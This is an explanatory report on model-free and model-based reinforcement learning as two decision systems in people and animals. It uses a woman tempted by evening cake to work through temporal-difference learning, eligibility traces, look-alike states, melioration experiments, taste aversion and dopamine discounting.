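# Model-free and model-based learning as two decision systems in people, and what each learns about delayed consequences

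## The two kinds of learner and the claim made about people

Reinforcement learning studies how people, animals and machines can learn from reward and punishment which actions work out best in the long run. Its methods fall into two broad families. Model-free methods keep a running score of how well each action has turned out and pick the action with the best score. Model-based methods learn what leads to what, and use this to work out what each action would bring. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain runs both kinds of learner in parallel. Many psychologists and neuroscientists now use the idea to explain why people eat cake even when they know that their diet matters.

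### An evening snack in the terms of the theory

A woman stands in her kitchen at nine in the evening, slightly hungry, with half a cake on the counter. A *state* is everything a learner can distinguish about its present situation. If she perceives no difference between an evening after a large dinner and an evening after a small one, they are the same state for her learning, even if they differ nutritionally. Her *actions* are the things she could do next, such as eat the cake, eat an apple or go to bed. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and hers may well be to eat cake when she is hungry in the kitchen at nine.

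*Reward* is the signal, positive or negative, that training pushes a learner to increase. Cake raises it, and heartburn at one in the morning lowers it. Although the everyday word suggests pleasure or something the woman would approve of on reflection, the technical term means neither. She can wholeheartedly endorse her diet without that endorsement being part of the signal.

*Value* is the total future reward that the learner expects from a state or an action, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1. The learner multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay:

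value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose each step is an hour, the cake brings a reward of +4 at once, and the heartburn brings −6 four hours later. With γ = 0.95, the heartburn's discounted value is about −4.9, so eating the cake has a value of about −0.9 and going to bed, with a value of 0, is better. With γ = 0.8, the heartburn's discounted value is only about −2.5, so eating the cake has a value of about +1.5 and she eats it. She has the same information in both cases but is more impatient in the second. Either kind of learner can be impatient in this way, so impatience doesn't distinguish them.

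### Looking a value up, or working it out

A model-free learner in the kitchen has a *stored value* for each action in each state, such as 3 for cake, 1 for apple and 0 for bed. It compares these numbers to choose an action. On each earlier evening, it raised or lowered a number depending on whether things went better or worse than expected, but it kept no record of *why* cake scores 3. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that a stored value lumps together everything the learner expects from that point on, so when one fact changes, the learner cannot tell which part of the total should change. In their example, hearing about a road block on the way home does not change the stored value of the usual route. The value falls only after the learner drives that way and gets stuck.

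A *planner*, or model-based learner, has a *transition model*, which represents which states follow from which actions and how often. It also has an estimate of what each outcome is worth. When choosing, it uses the model to predict what will follow, such as going to bed after eating cake and then probably getting heartburn, and adds up the discounted rewards along the way. If it learns at ten to nine that the road home has closed, or that this cake contains something her stomach cannot tolerate, the sum it computes at nine will be different.

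Planning takes time and effort. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences to consider, and real life offers more than three options. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory, so the learner looks up stored answers instead of working them out. The planner has to work out the answer afresh each time, using attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. Both run out quickly as the planner looks more steps ahead.

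The drawback of stored values is that they take many trials to become reliable. Daw and colleagues simulated both learners on the same simple task, starting them off equally uncertain, and found that the model-based learner's estimates were less uncertain early in training. A single observation changed its estimates for every earlier step at once, whereas the model-free learner had to carry the new information back through its stored values gradually.

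With enough experience of a stable world, though, the stored values become accurate. Drummond and Niv describe model-free choice as optimal once learning has converged. The theory gives no reason to think the stored-value learner is stupid. Its weaknesses appear when it has little experience or when something has recently changed.

### From puzzle boxes to the 2005 proposal

The model-free idea is the older one. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the animal pulled a string or pressed a bar. A cat would claw at everything until it happened to do the right thing. Over repeated trials its escape time might fall from 300 seconds to six or seven. Thorndike generalised from such results in his law of effect. In its 1911 wording, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected to the situation, and a response followed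 by discomfort becomes less so. The psychologist Eliot Hearst points out that, on this account, satisfaction strengthens the bond but is not part of what the animal learns, so the animal never comes to expect anything.

Edward Tolman, writing a generation later, thought this account of rats was far too simple. He argued that a rat in a maze builds a cognitive map and consults it. The best-known evidence is latent learning. Rats that had explored a maze without finding food there learned the way to food, once it was added, faster than rats new to the maze. Stimulus-response theorists had their own explanations for this, so the result is less decisive than textbooks often suggest. Dolan and Dayan also describe an experiment that used levers instead of a maze. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a sodium solution. The experimenters later deprived them of salt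 and tested them with a lever that delivered nothing. The rats that had earned sodium pressed more, because they had learned that the drink was salty before they needed salt.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) introduced a clean test that the field had lacked and that could be applied to one ordinary action. Later work builds on the test's logic, which is explained step by step below.

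Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received a second kind for free, whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and, by pairing food with illness, made half the rats averse to the earned food and the other half averse to the free food. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it produced nothing. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

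Each part of the design rules out an alternative explanation. Both groups had been ill and had gone off a food, so general queasiness cannot account for the difference, and a follow-up test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever was absent while the aversion formed, so no rat had ever pressed it and then felt sick. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, stress why the final test runs without food: if pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, a drop in pressing has to come from combining the knowledge that the lever brings this pellet with the knowledge that this pellet is now disgusting. A planner can do this, but a learner that relies on a stored value for pressing cannot, because that value has not changed since training ended.

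After long training on a single lever for a single food, rats can fail this test and keep pressing for a pellet they would refuse to eat. Psychologists call such a response a *habit*, meaning one that persists when its outcome is no longer wanted. Repetition does not always produce habits, since rats with two levers and two foods stay sensitive to a change in a food's value even after extensive training. The reward schedule also matters. The earliest experiments all failed to find this sensitivity, which Perez and Dickinson attribute to schedules on which a press produced food only after some time had passed since the last reward. Adams and Dickinson had instead given each press a fixed chance of producing food. In 1985 Dickinson argued that overtrained animals form habits because they no longer experience any link between how much they work and how much food they get, rather than because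 of the amount of training itself.

A rat that stops pressing has shown that it uses knowledge of the outcome. If it keeps pressing, the test shows that it does not use that knowledge, but not whether it is acting on a stored value or on a Thorndike-style bond with no value in it, since either would keep it pressing.

Lesion studies then suggested that the two patterns depend on different parts of the brain. In results that Drummond and Niv reproduce, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remained sensitive to devaluation after training long enough to make other rats insensitive. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, kept pressing despite devaluation after only moderate training. Each kind of control seems able to work when the other is disabled.

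Daw and colleagues set out to explain this evidence. They identified habits with stored values in the dorsolateral striatum, and flexible, outcome-sensitive action with a planner centred on the prefrontal cortex. They suggested that the learner with the less uncertain estimate of an action's value controls the choice. Their simulations reproduced the effects of long training and of having two levers. This one idea explained a good deal, but they matched only the broad pattern of known results and did not attempt a close numerical fit. Almost all of those results came from rats. As they acknowledge, strictly separating the two learners was also a simplification, because the brain circuits involved are heavily interconnected.

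### Five words that do not mean the same thing

"Model-free", "habitual", "fast", "unconscious" and "System 1" name different properties, though writers on this subject often treat them as interchangeable. "Model-free" describes a computation. "Habitual" describes behaviour that persists in a devaluation test. "Fast" refers to how long a process takes, and "unconscious" to whether a person can report it. "System 1" is the label Daniel Kahneman popularised for quick, effortless judgement of every kind, much of which, such as reading a word or recognising a face, involves no choice between rewards.

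A choice's being quick, or hard for the person to explain, is only weak evidence that it came from stored values. A driver who sees a "road closed" sign and turns off at once has quickly used a model to look one step ahead. The woman in the kitchen may be fully aware of the pull of the cake, whatever computation lies behind it. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that habits need not involve any representation of expected reward, in which case they would not be model-free reinforcement learning. Dolan and Dayan are sympathetic to the two-learner picture, but they doubt that "model-based", "goal-directed" and "declarative" (knowledge a person can state) coincide.

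### Three claims

Applied to people and their diets, the account makes three claims. The first is that people have both a model-free learner and a planner. The second is that the model-free learner learns from experience, while words and symbols mainly inform the planner. The third is that the model-free learner gives too little weight to delayed harms. Any one of these could be false even if the other two were true.

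The claim that people have two such systems is the one closest to the 2005 paper, though that paper's evidence for it came from other species. Early devaluation experiments with human volunteers gave results like those from rats, but researchers now dispute how readily people form habits of this kind. Counting only two systems is also a simplification. Drummond and Niv think the brain probably has a further method, choosing by recalling single past episodes. Dolan and Dayan add Pavlovian responses, such as approaching food on sight, which occur whether or not they do any good.

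The claim about words rests on the road-block argument. If stored values change only through *prediction errors* (differences between what the learner had expected and what it then receives or comes to expect), a doctor's warning cannot change them directly. The rat experiments bear on this only indirectly, because the rats learned about the pellets by eating them and falling ill, not by being told. Dolan and Dayan discuss evidence that a planner can train stored values by replaying experiences internally. If people do this with imagined outcomes, being told something could eventually change their stored values indirectly, which is why the claim includes the word "mainly".

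The 2005 theory does not imply that the model-free learner neglects delayed harms, which is the claim that matters most for the cake. Daw and colleagues contrast their view, in which both learners pursue the same ends, with accounts from economics in which an impulsive, irrational system interferes with a rational one. A stored value is meant to include everything that follows from an action, so if a woman gets heartburn after every slice of cake, the value she has stored for eating it should gradually fall. The claim that this learner neglects the future needs a further premise, that many real harms arrive too late, or too mixed up with the effects of other actions, to change the stored value of the action that caused them. Diabetes, for example, may come twenty years after the cake, and nobody can learn from repeated trials of it as they can with heartburn, which comes four hours after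 a slice and can come again the next day.

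## How trial-and-error learning handles a delayed cost

When a cost is delayed, a model-free learner has to work out which of its earlier actions caused it. Walsh and Anderson (2013), in *Navigating complex decision spaces*, call this the problem of temporal credit assignment. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* illustrates it with compliments to a cook. "The seasoning was perfect" identifies one thing the cook did, while "great dinner!" could refer to any of it. Heartburn at one in the morning is even less specific, because nothing about it identifies the cake as the cause.

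For example, a snack might bring +2 at once and −3 ten steps later, while abstaining brings 0. The snack's true value is then 2 − 3γ¹⁰, which is about +0.20 at γ = 0.95 and about −0.71 at γ = 0.99. As with the cake and the heartburn, the better choice depends on the discount factor. Eating the snack is better when γ is below about 0.96, and abstaining is better above that.

A learner with γ = 0.95 that eats the snack is choosing correctly, given how steeply it discounts. γ also does not have to be a fixed trait. *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* reports that people who chose repeatedly between 5 yen sooner and 20 yen later in a foraging game could adjust how steeply they discounted to suit the game. The rest of the example uses γ = 0.99, which makes eating the snack a mistake, so that any failure comes from the learning and not from impatience.

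### The temporal-difference update

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, present the usual model-free method, temporal-difference learning. After every step the learner computes a prediction error, δ, and uses it to correct one stored value:

δ = r + γV′ − V

new V = V + αδ

V is the stored value of the state the learner has just left or the action it has just taken. The reward received on the way is r, and V′ is the stored value of the state it has now reached. The sum r + γV′ estimates the same quantity as V, but it is made one step later and includes a reward the learner actually received. If this later estimate is lower than V, δ is negative and V falls toward it by a fraction α, the learning rate, which is between 0 and 1.

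With this rule, the learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. If it has already stored a low value for lying in bed with an overfull stomach, the prediction error comes when it enters that state, before any heartburn. Something similar seems to happen in people. In *Learning from delayed feedback*, Walsh and Anderson (2011) recorded brain activity while volunteers made two decisions before getting feedback. A response that researchers link to negative prediction errors followed bad feedback, and *Neural Correlates of Temporal Credit Assignment* reports that it also followed bad intermediate states. People were evidently judging the intermediate state by what they expected to follow. A planner would do the same, so the finding is consistent with temporal-difference learning but doesn't rule out planning.

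However, each update moves information back only one step. Ten states separate the snack from the end of the episode, and the cost comes when the learner leaves the tenth. Suppose all stored values start at 0 and α = 1, so each update corrects the whole error.

| Repetition | What the cost changes | Stored value of the snack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 10 falls to −3 | +2 |
| 2 | State 9 falls to −2.97 | +2 |
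| 3 to 9 | States 8 to 2 fall, one per repetition | +2 |
| 10 | State 1 falls to −2.74 | +2 |
| 11 | The snack itself | −0.71 |

For the first ten repetitions, the learner experiences the full delayed harm but still values the snack as a clear gain. The harm first affects the snack's learned value on the eleventh repetition.

Eleven repetitions is the best case. A learner in a variable world needs a small α, or its stored values will swing with every lucky or unlucky evening. With α = 0.1, the cost still first affects the snack's stored value on the eleventh repetition, but only very slightly. After fifty repetitions that value is about +1.96, and it doesn't drop below zero, the value of abstaining, until about the 128th. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards in machine learning, makes the general point that a late reward leaves one-step estimates badly biased for a long time.

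### Eligibility traces

A learner can shorten this by keeping a record of what it did recently. An *eligibility trace* is a number attached to each recent state or action. It goes up by 1 when the learner visits the state or takes the action, and after every step the learner multiplies it by γλ, where λ is another number between 0 and 1. When a prediction error occurs, every stored value with a trace changes:

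change in each stored value = α × δ × its trace

With λ = 0, the trace vanishes after one step, which gives the one-step rule. With λ = 1, it fades only at the rate set by the discount factor, so the learner credits an action with the full discounted sum of the outcomes that followed it.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the trace on the snack is multiplied by 0.891 at each step, so about 32% of it is left after ten steps. When the −3 arrives on the first evening, that share of the error reaches the snack directly and, with α = 0.1, lowers its stored value by roughly 0.09. The states in between get larger shares and pass them back on later evenings in the ordinary way. The snack's value now drops below zero on about the 23rd repetition instead of the 128th.

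A learner could estimate an action's value from one real reward plus the stored value of the next state, from two real rewards plus the stored value of the state after that, and so on. The textbook chapter *Eligibility Traces* shows that λ also sets a weighted average of these estimates, in which each additional real reward shrinks the weight by a factor of λ. A learner with a high λ therefore relies more on the rewards it actually received and less on stored values. An engineer can set λ to any value, but in an animal, brain chemistry limits how long a trace lasts.

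### When later states look alike

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner can distinguish the third hour after a snack from the third hour after no snack. Sometimes that is realistic. *Spatio-Temporal Credit Assignment in Neuronal Population Learning* gives the example of getting a beer by going to the kitchen and opening the fridge. The beer comes late, but each stage is recognisably closer to it. The paper contrasts this with taking a pill for a headache, where the effect just takes a while to appear.

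Suppose, then, that the ten states after the decision look the same whether or not the learner snacked, and that it snacks on half of all evenings. The tenth state leads to −3 on half the occasions and to 0 on the others, so its stored value settles at −1.5. That average works its way back, and by the first state it has become a discounted charge of about 1.36, which both actions incur:

snack: 2 − 1.36 = +0.64

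abstaining: 0 − 1.36 = −1.36

The true values are −0.71 and 0, but in the learned values the snack keeps its full +2 advantage. More practice won't help, because these learned values are the ones on which learning settles. A higher γ won't help either, because it increases the penalty on both actions equally. The stored values reflect that evenings tend to end badly, but they don't connect this with the snack.

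This failure differs from slow learning, but an outside observer could easily confuse the two, or attribute either to impatience, because in all three cases the person keeps eating.

A long trace avoids the problem because it connects the cost directly to the action the learner took, without going through the look-alike states. With λ = 1, the learner in effect compares evenings that began with a snack against evenings that did not, and it arrives at values of −0.71 and 0. In general, the snack's advantage settles at 2 − 3(γλ)¹⁰, so abstaining wins only when λ is above about 0.97. At λ = 0.9, which sped up learning so much when the states were distinct, the snack permanently stays ahead by about 1.05.

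*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) uses this dependence to detect missing information. Learners with different settings of λ end up with the same values when states contain all the relevant information, but their values can differ when states leave some of it out. The paper proposes the size of this difference as a measure of how much is missing. In simulations of a simple maze, the difference was zero when the learner could see everything it needed, and it grew as the experimenters made more of the maze look alike.

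The drawback of λ = 1 is that the learner also attributes to the snack the rewards from everything else that happened that evening. Suppose each of the ten steps also brings a random reward of +1 or −1, from phone calls, television and the neighbours. The discounted total of these rewards has a standard deviation of about 3, and the quantity the learner is trying to detect is 0.71. The learner would need around 70 evenings with a snack before the average result was two standard errors below zero. One-step learning largely avoids this problem, because the stored value of the next state already averages over many evenings. *RUDDER* formally derives the same trade-off, showing that delay gives one-step learning a lasting bias and learning from complete outcomes a higher variance.

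### Experiments in which the better-paying option lowers later pay

In 1993, Richard Herrnstein and colleagues devised a laboratory game with the same structure as the choice about the snack. One option always gives a larger immediate reward, but choosing it reduces the later rewards from both options. Psychologists call the tendency to choose it anyway *melioration*.

Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, ran a version with 78 students, who each made 250 choices between two buttons. If h is the number of times that a student had pressed the long-term button in the last ten choices, the payoffs (apart from a little random noise) were:

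long-term button: 10 + 7h

short-term button: 30 + 7h

Pressing the long-term button lowers the current payoff by 20 points and raises each of the next ten by 7, or 70 in all. Someone who always presses it eventually earns 80 points per choice, compared with 30 for someone who never does. The short-term button is better only for a learner whose γ is below about 0.75 per choice. That is very steep discounting for choices made in quick succession, so if students fail at this game, impatience is unlikely to be the reason.

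The experimenters told participants to maximise their long-run total but did not explain how the buttons worked. One group saw only the points they earned. A second group also saw the true number of points the other button would have earned. A third group saw a false number for the other button, which made the long-term option look five points better on every choice.

| What students saw besides their own points | Long-term choices | Share of the possible points earned |
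|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 67% |
| The true payoff of the other button | 21% | 51% |
| A false payoff favouring the long-term button | 90% | 93% |

Without extra information, students divided their choices about evenly. True information made their choices much worse. In that group, 19% tried the long-term button once and never again, which nobody in the other two groups did. The third group succeeded with an extra number on the screen, which rules out the explanation that the number was simply confusing.

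Otto and Love reproduced the order of the three groups with a single model-free learner that kept traces and updated the stored values of both the pressed and the unpressed button. Each truthful figure for the unpressed button gave the learner further evidence that the short-term button paid 20 more. The numerical fit was loose, but they used the same settings for all three groups. Within the second group, students whose choices suggested that they gave more weight to the unpressed button's payoff tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.48).

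Otto and Love use this result to argue against a popular theory in which a "hot" emotional system competes with a "cool" reflective one. They don't deny that such systems exist, but they argue that these data can be explained without them. The same caution applies to the two learners in the 2005 proposal. A person who repeatedly takes the option that is worse in the long run does not necessarily have two systems in conflict, because a single learner with poor information about its state will make the same choices.

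If poor information is the problem, showing people the state should help. *Short-term gains, long-term pains* (Gureckis and Love, 2009) tested this with a game called "Farming on Mars", in which players choose between two robots that produce oxygen. The payoffs again depend on the player's recent choices. Some players saw a row of ten indicator lights that tracked the hidden state, which was how many of their recent choices had gone to the robot that was better in the long term. These players chose better than players without the lights. Cues that made it easy to generalise from one state to the next helped more than cues that made it hard.

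A follow-up by Zaval and Gureckis (2010), *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning in a Dynamic Decision Making Task*, complicates this. Students each made 500 choices with either no lights, two, five or ten on screen. Each light stood for exactly one state only in the ten-light version. The researchers excluded 12 of the 192 students for pressing one button almost throughout. Students with ten lights made more long-term choices than those with two or five, as the account of look-alike states predicts. But they did not clearly beat the students with no lights (p = 0.06), who should have done worst because nothing on screen distinguished one state from another. Perhaps people with no display keep track of their own recent choices and a misleading display discourages this, but the experiment can't establish whether that is the reason.

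The five lights formed a circle, and a player who moved steadily from the worst state to the best saw the light go round twice, so each position stood for one poor state and one good one. In a second experiment with 40 students, some who had this display lingered at the point where the light was about to return to the position that had earlier meant the lowest pay. They seemed to have attached a value to the light, as a model-free learner does when it can't tell two states apart. On average, though, students with this display chose the long-term robot about as often as those whose light went round only once (52% against 54%).

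In *Learning in noise*, also from 2009, Gureckis and Love made either the state cues or the payoffs unreliable. Unreliable state cues harmed learning more than equally noisy payoffs, which sometimes helped because they prompted people to explore. This fits the idea that knowing which state one is in is the harder part of the problem.

Hidden states explain only part of the difficulty. In a related game, the best policy is to choose A every time, but once A makes up more than about 30% of a player's last twenty choices, its payoff dips before it recovers. Simple temporal-difference models and many players get stuck at that point, though a substantial number of people get past it. Otto, Markman and colleagues (2009), in *When Things Get Worse before They Get Better*, gave this game to 40 students and varied only the framing. Students either gained or lost points, and were trying either to win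 a raffle ticket or to avoid losing one. When the two frames matched (gaining points to win a ticket, or limiting losses to keep one), students chose A 59% and 52% of the time. When the frames clashed, they chose it 39% and 33% of the time, even though the states were equally hard to see in every group. The experimenters propose that people compare each payoff with a running average of recent ones, and that those in a matching frame update this average more slowly and so react less to a dip.

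### Why a diet is a hard case

Model-free learning converges on an action's long-run value, including delayed harms, if the discount factor γ is high, the states carry the relevant information, and both actions are repeated enough times. Dieting does not meet the last two conditions.

A person's state after one slice of cake is nearly the same as after none. A slice might add fifty grams of fat, and a person's weight varies by many times that from one morning to the next. It takes hundreds of slices to make a clear difference, and neither a mirror nor bathroom scales can show which of them mattered. By the time the harm appears, as tight trousers or a bad blood test, the person has had days of eating salad as well as days of eating cake.

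People eat snacks thousands of times, but trial-and-error learning can pass a harm back one step at a time only if the person repeats the whole sequence from snack to harm. That is possible with heartburn but not with diabetes. A memory trace of the snack could link it to diabetes only if the trace lasted until the illness came and set the snack apart from everything else in those years.

Even the first condition is stricter than it sounds, because γ applies at every step. If a step is an hour, γ = 0.99 gives a cost one year away almost no weight. For that cost to keep half its weight, γ would have to be about 0.99992.

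Discounting also explains less about failed diets than people often suppose. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a review from a reinforcement-learning perspective, points out that people often abandon a plan when something around them or inside them changes, as when a dieter who meant to skip dessert is offered cake. In the terms used here, being hungry with cake in view is a different state from planning the week's meals after breakfast, and it has its own stored values. Those values come from earlier evenings with cake, when the +2 always arrived promptly.

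## How long a delay living learners can bridge

In an animal, an eligibility trace has to be a physical change in the brain that lasts until the outcome arrives. Most of the changes that experimenters have measured last seconds, but for food the delay can be several hours.

### A few seconds at the synapse

Much of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into the striatum and elsewhere. On the standard account, a burst of dopamine carries the prediction error, because these neurons fire more when things go better than expected. To produce learning, this signal has to change the synapses (the junctions between neurons) that were active when the animal acted.

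*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes a 2014 experiment in which Yagishita and colleagues measured how late dopamine can arrive and still strengthen a synapse. They released glutamate, which normally carries incoming signals, onto a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits, and immediately made the neuron fire three times. They repeated this pairing ten times in about a second. After various delays, they used light to trigger 0.3 seconds of activity in the dopamine fibres. After 15 rounds, they checked whether the spine had grown, which indicates a stronger synapse. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) reports that dopamine enlarged spines only within a few seconds after the pairing. With a window this short, it matters when the count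 begins. The original paper counted the delay from the start of the one-second series of pairings, and the later review counted it from the end.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that dopamine strengthens the responses of certain striatal neurons to sensory stimuli that came just before it. Those neurons act on the dopamine neurons, and the resulting signal closely matches γV′ − V, the core of the temporal-difference update. Because γ is below 1, some discounting seems to be built into the circuit.

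Heartburn that starts four hours after a slice of cake comes thousands of times too late for this window. A temporal-difference learner can still link the two by passing value back through the states in between, but only if it can tell those states apart.

### Feedback that comes a few seconds late

People can learn from feedback that arrives after several seconds, though apparently in a somewhat different way. In 2011, Foerde and Shohamy scanned volunteers while they learned by trial and error. According to *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback*, immediate feedback engaged the striatum, while feedback delayed by a couple of seconds produced pronounced activity in the hippocampus, which people need for remembering events. *Instrumental learning in social interactions* adds that the volunteers remembered the feedback events better when the feedback was delayed.

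A scan can't show whether a region is necessary, so the researchers also studied patients. People with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the striatum, had trouble learning from immediate feedback but not from delayed feedback. People with amnesia and presumed damage around the hippocampus had the opposite problem. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than either alone, because if delayed feedback were simply harder to learn from, both groups should have struggled with it most.

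The effect of delay also depends on the kind of task. *Does Acute Stress Impact Declarative and Procedural Learning?* reviews experiments in which people sorted items into categories. Delayed feedback hurt their learning when they had to pick up the categories procedurally, by practice, but not when they could learn them declaratively, as knowledge they could state. Even in procedural learning, though, immediate feedback is not always best. In one category task cited in *The effect of feedback timing on category learning and feedback processing*, people were most accurate when feedback came after half a second, and less accurate when it came at once or after a full second.

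The division between the striatum and the hippocampus is probably less clean than the patient studies suggest. *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning* found that children's striatal volume correlated with their learning scores for both immediate and delayed feedback. Volume is a cruder measure than brain activity during a task, but the paper notes that clear dissociations are also uncommon in healthy young adults. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* suggests that learning from immediate and delayed feedback shares mechanisms, because the brain response that researchers link to prediction errors still occurs when feedback is late, though it is usually smaller. It is also unclear why the hippocampus doesn't help at short delays. *Timescales of learning in the basal ganglia and the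 hippocampus* suggests that the hippocampus may respond only to longer delays, or that the prefrontal cortex may suppress it when the striatum is sufficient.

These experiments don't establish that the striatum is the model-free learner and the hippocampus the planner. Someone can remember that a blue card brought a reward last time, and choose it again, without predicting a sequence of consequences. All the delays were also a matter of seconds, so the experiments offer little evidence about whether the hippocampus could link an outcome to a particular action months earlier.

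### Food is an exception

In the mid-twentieth century, John Garcia and colleagues gave rats a saccharin solution, which rats normally prefer, and paired it with gamma radiation, which made them ill. *Brain Signaling of Indispensable Amino Acid Deficiency* reports that the rats became averse to saccharin. This effect, called conditioned taste aversion, also occurs in people, snails and slugs. It can form after one pairing, even when the illness begins several hours after the meal.

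Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, investigated how mice connect a flavour with an illness that comes later. They let mice drink sweetened grape Kool-Aid and thirty minutes later injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The drink was new to some of the mice, while others had already had it on four earlier days. Two days after the injection, the mice could choose between Kool-Aid and water. Those for which the drink had been new strongly avoided it. The others still preferred it to water, although they had been just as ill after drinking it.

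The researchers recorded from the central amygdala of mice, where 34% of neurons responded to the new flavour and 11% to water. Nearly all the flavour neurons went quiet once the mouse stopped drinking, and the illness later reactivated them, so continued firing does not seem to explain how mice bridge the delay. The researchers also reactivated the flavour neurons without the illness, by using light to stimulate the hindbrain neurons that signal it. This stimulation, half an hour after the drink, was enough to create an aversion. The flavour neurons that it reactivated most strongly were also the ones that responded more to the flavour at the later test.

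Something must still mark those neurons as the recent ones, and Zimmerman and colleagues propose that a biochemical eligibility trace does this. A new flavour raised the activity of an enzyme, protein kinase A, in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, while a familiar flavour hardly raised it. This is much shorter than the thirty-minute delay, so the proposal relies on slower changes that the enzyme presumably sets off, which they did not measure. They also leave open how precisely animals link illness to one new flavour among several.

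Taste-aversion learning solves the credit-assignment problem, but it relies on strong built-in assumptions. It treats food as the cause of sickness, and unfamiliar food as the most likely cause. These assumptions can be wrong, so an animal may come to avoid a food that had nothing to do with its illness. *Taste Processing* notes that further safe experience with the taste can extinguish the aversion, but an animal that avoids the food doesn't get that experience.

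As in the devaluation experiments, illness lowers the worth of the food but not the stored value of the action that obtained it. If a woman gets sick after eating a cake made with an unfamiliar liqueur, she may find the taste repulsive the next day, but any value she has stored for walking to the counter at nine in the evening has not changed yet.

Animals also learn to reject a diet that lacks an essential amino acid, so the illness need not come from a poison. Even when the harm is purely nutritional, the brain areas that may support the aversion become active within hours of the meal.

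### Liking as an early estimate

Even when a meal makes nobody ill, its real benefit arrives only after the gut has digested it. Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the immediate pleasure of a taste, from "wanting", the pull that a food exerts on behaviour. Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 2005 proposal, builds on this distinction in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022). He proposes that animals cope with the delay by using liking as a quick guess at what the food will turn out to be worth.

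The guess enters learning through an extra term in the prediction error. Writing φ for the taste-based estimate, and leaving out discounting as Dayan does:

δ = r + (φ′ − φ) + V′ − V

Suppose digestion will deliver a reward of 1 and the taste predicts this correctly. At the first bite, φ jumps from 0 to 1, so the learner immediately gets a prediction error of +1 and can credit whatever led to the food. When digestion is complete, r is 1 and φ falls from 1 to 0. These cancel, so there is no further prediction error. The changes in φ over a whole meal always sum to zero, which is why the guess can speed up learning without changing the values the learner finally settles on.

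A misleading taste signals a reward that doesn't match the food's nutrition. Dayan simulated three foods. The first was equally sweet and nutritious, and its value rose quickly to the right level and stayed there. The second was not sweet but highly nutritious, and its value rose slowly to a higher level. The third was very sweet but had no nutrition, and its value rose almost at once, then fell to zero as the expected reward failed to arrive. To Dayan's knowledge, nobody had run this experiment on animals, so these curves are predictions.

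There is better evidence that animals learn separately from taste and from digestion. Experimenters can let an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers a different one into its stomach. In these studies, how much the animal drinks over the long run and how attracted it is to the drink depend on what the gut receives. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose but seems to produce little of this later signal from the gut.

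The early guess doesn't fully solve the delay problem. When it is wrong, the learner still has to apply the correction to the right food. Dayan cites experiments in which animals given nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart were poor at telling which pellet had which effect. Dayan thinks eligibility traces would be too noisy to help over gaps that long.

Cake has as much energy as its taste suggests, so the signal from the gut an hour later confirms the taste. The misleading food in Dayan's simulation is closer to artificially sweetened cola. Dayan argues that the gut signal does more to drive overeating than clever flavouring does. If so, the delayed effect of cake that dieters are best equipped to learn from makes them want it more.

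### Neurons with different discount factors

So far this report has given each learner one discount factor, but dopamine neurons appear to have many different ones. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice with four odours, which signalled that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. On average, the 50 dopamine neurons they analysed responded less to odours that signalled longer delays. *Time representation in reinforcement learning models of the basal ganglia* describes the same pattern in earlier recordings from monkeys, with delays of 1 to 16 seconds. The new finding was that the neurons differed greatly from one another. Some responded only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew.

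Masset and colleagues fitted a discount factor to each neuron and found an average of 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 0.3% of its value, and at 0.77, one standard deviation higher, it keeps about 7%. In a second task, in which mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward, the average was 0.42. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the two estimates correlated at 0.45, so a neuron's discount factor seems to be partly a property of the cell.

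Learning values with several discount factors preserves information about a reward's size and delay that a single discount factor loses. To a learner with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is four steps away is worth about 6.56, the same as a reward of 6.56 available now. A second learner with γ = 0.5 values the distant reward at only about 0.63, but still values the immediate one at 6.56. Comparing the two learners' values therefore shows that the first reward is large and late.

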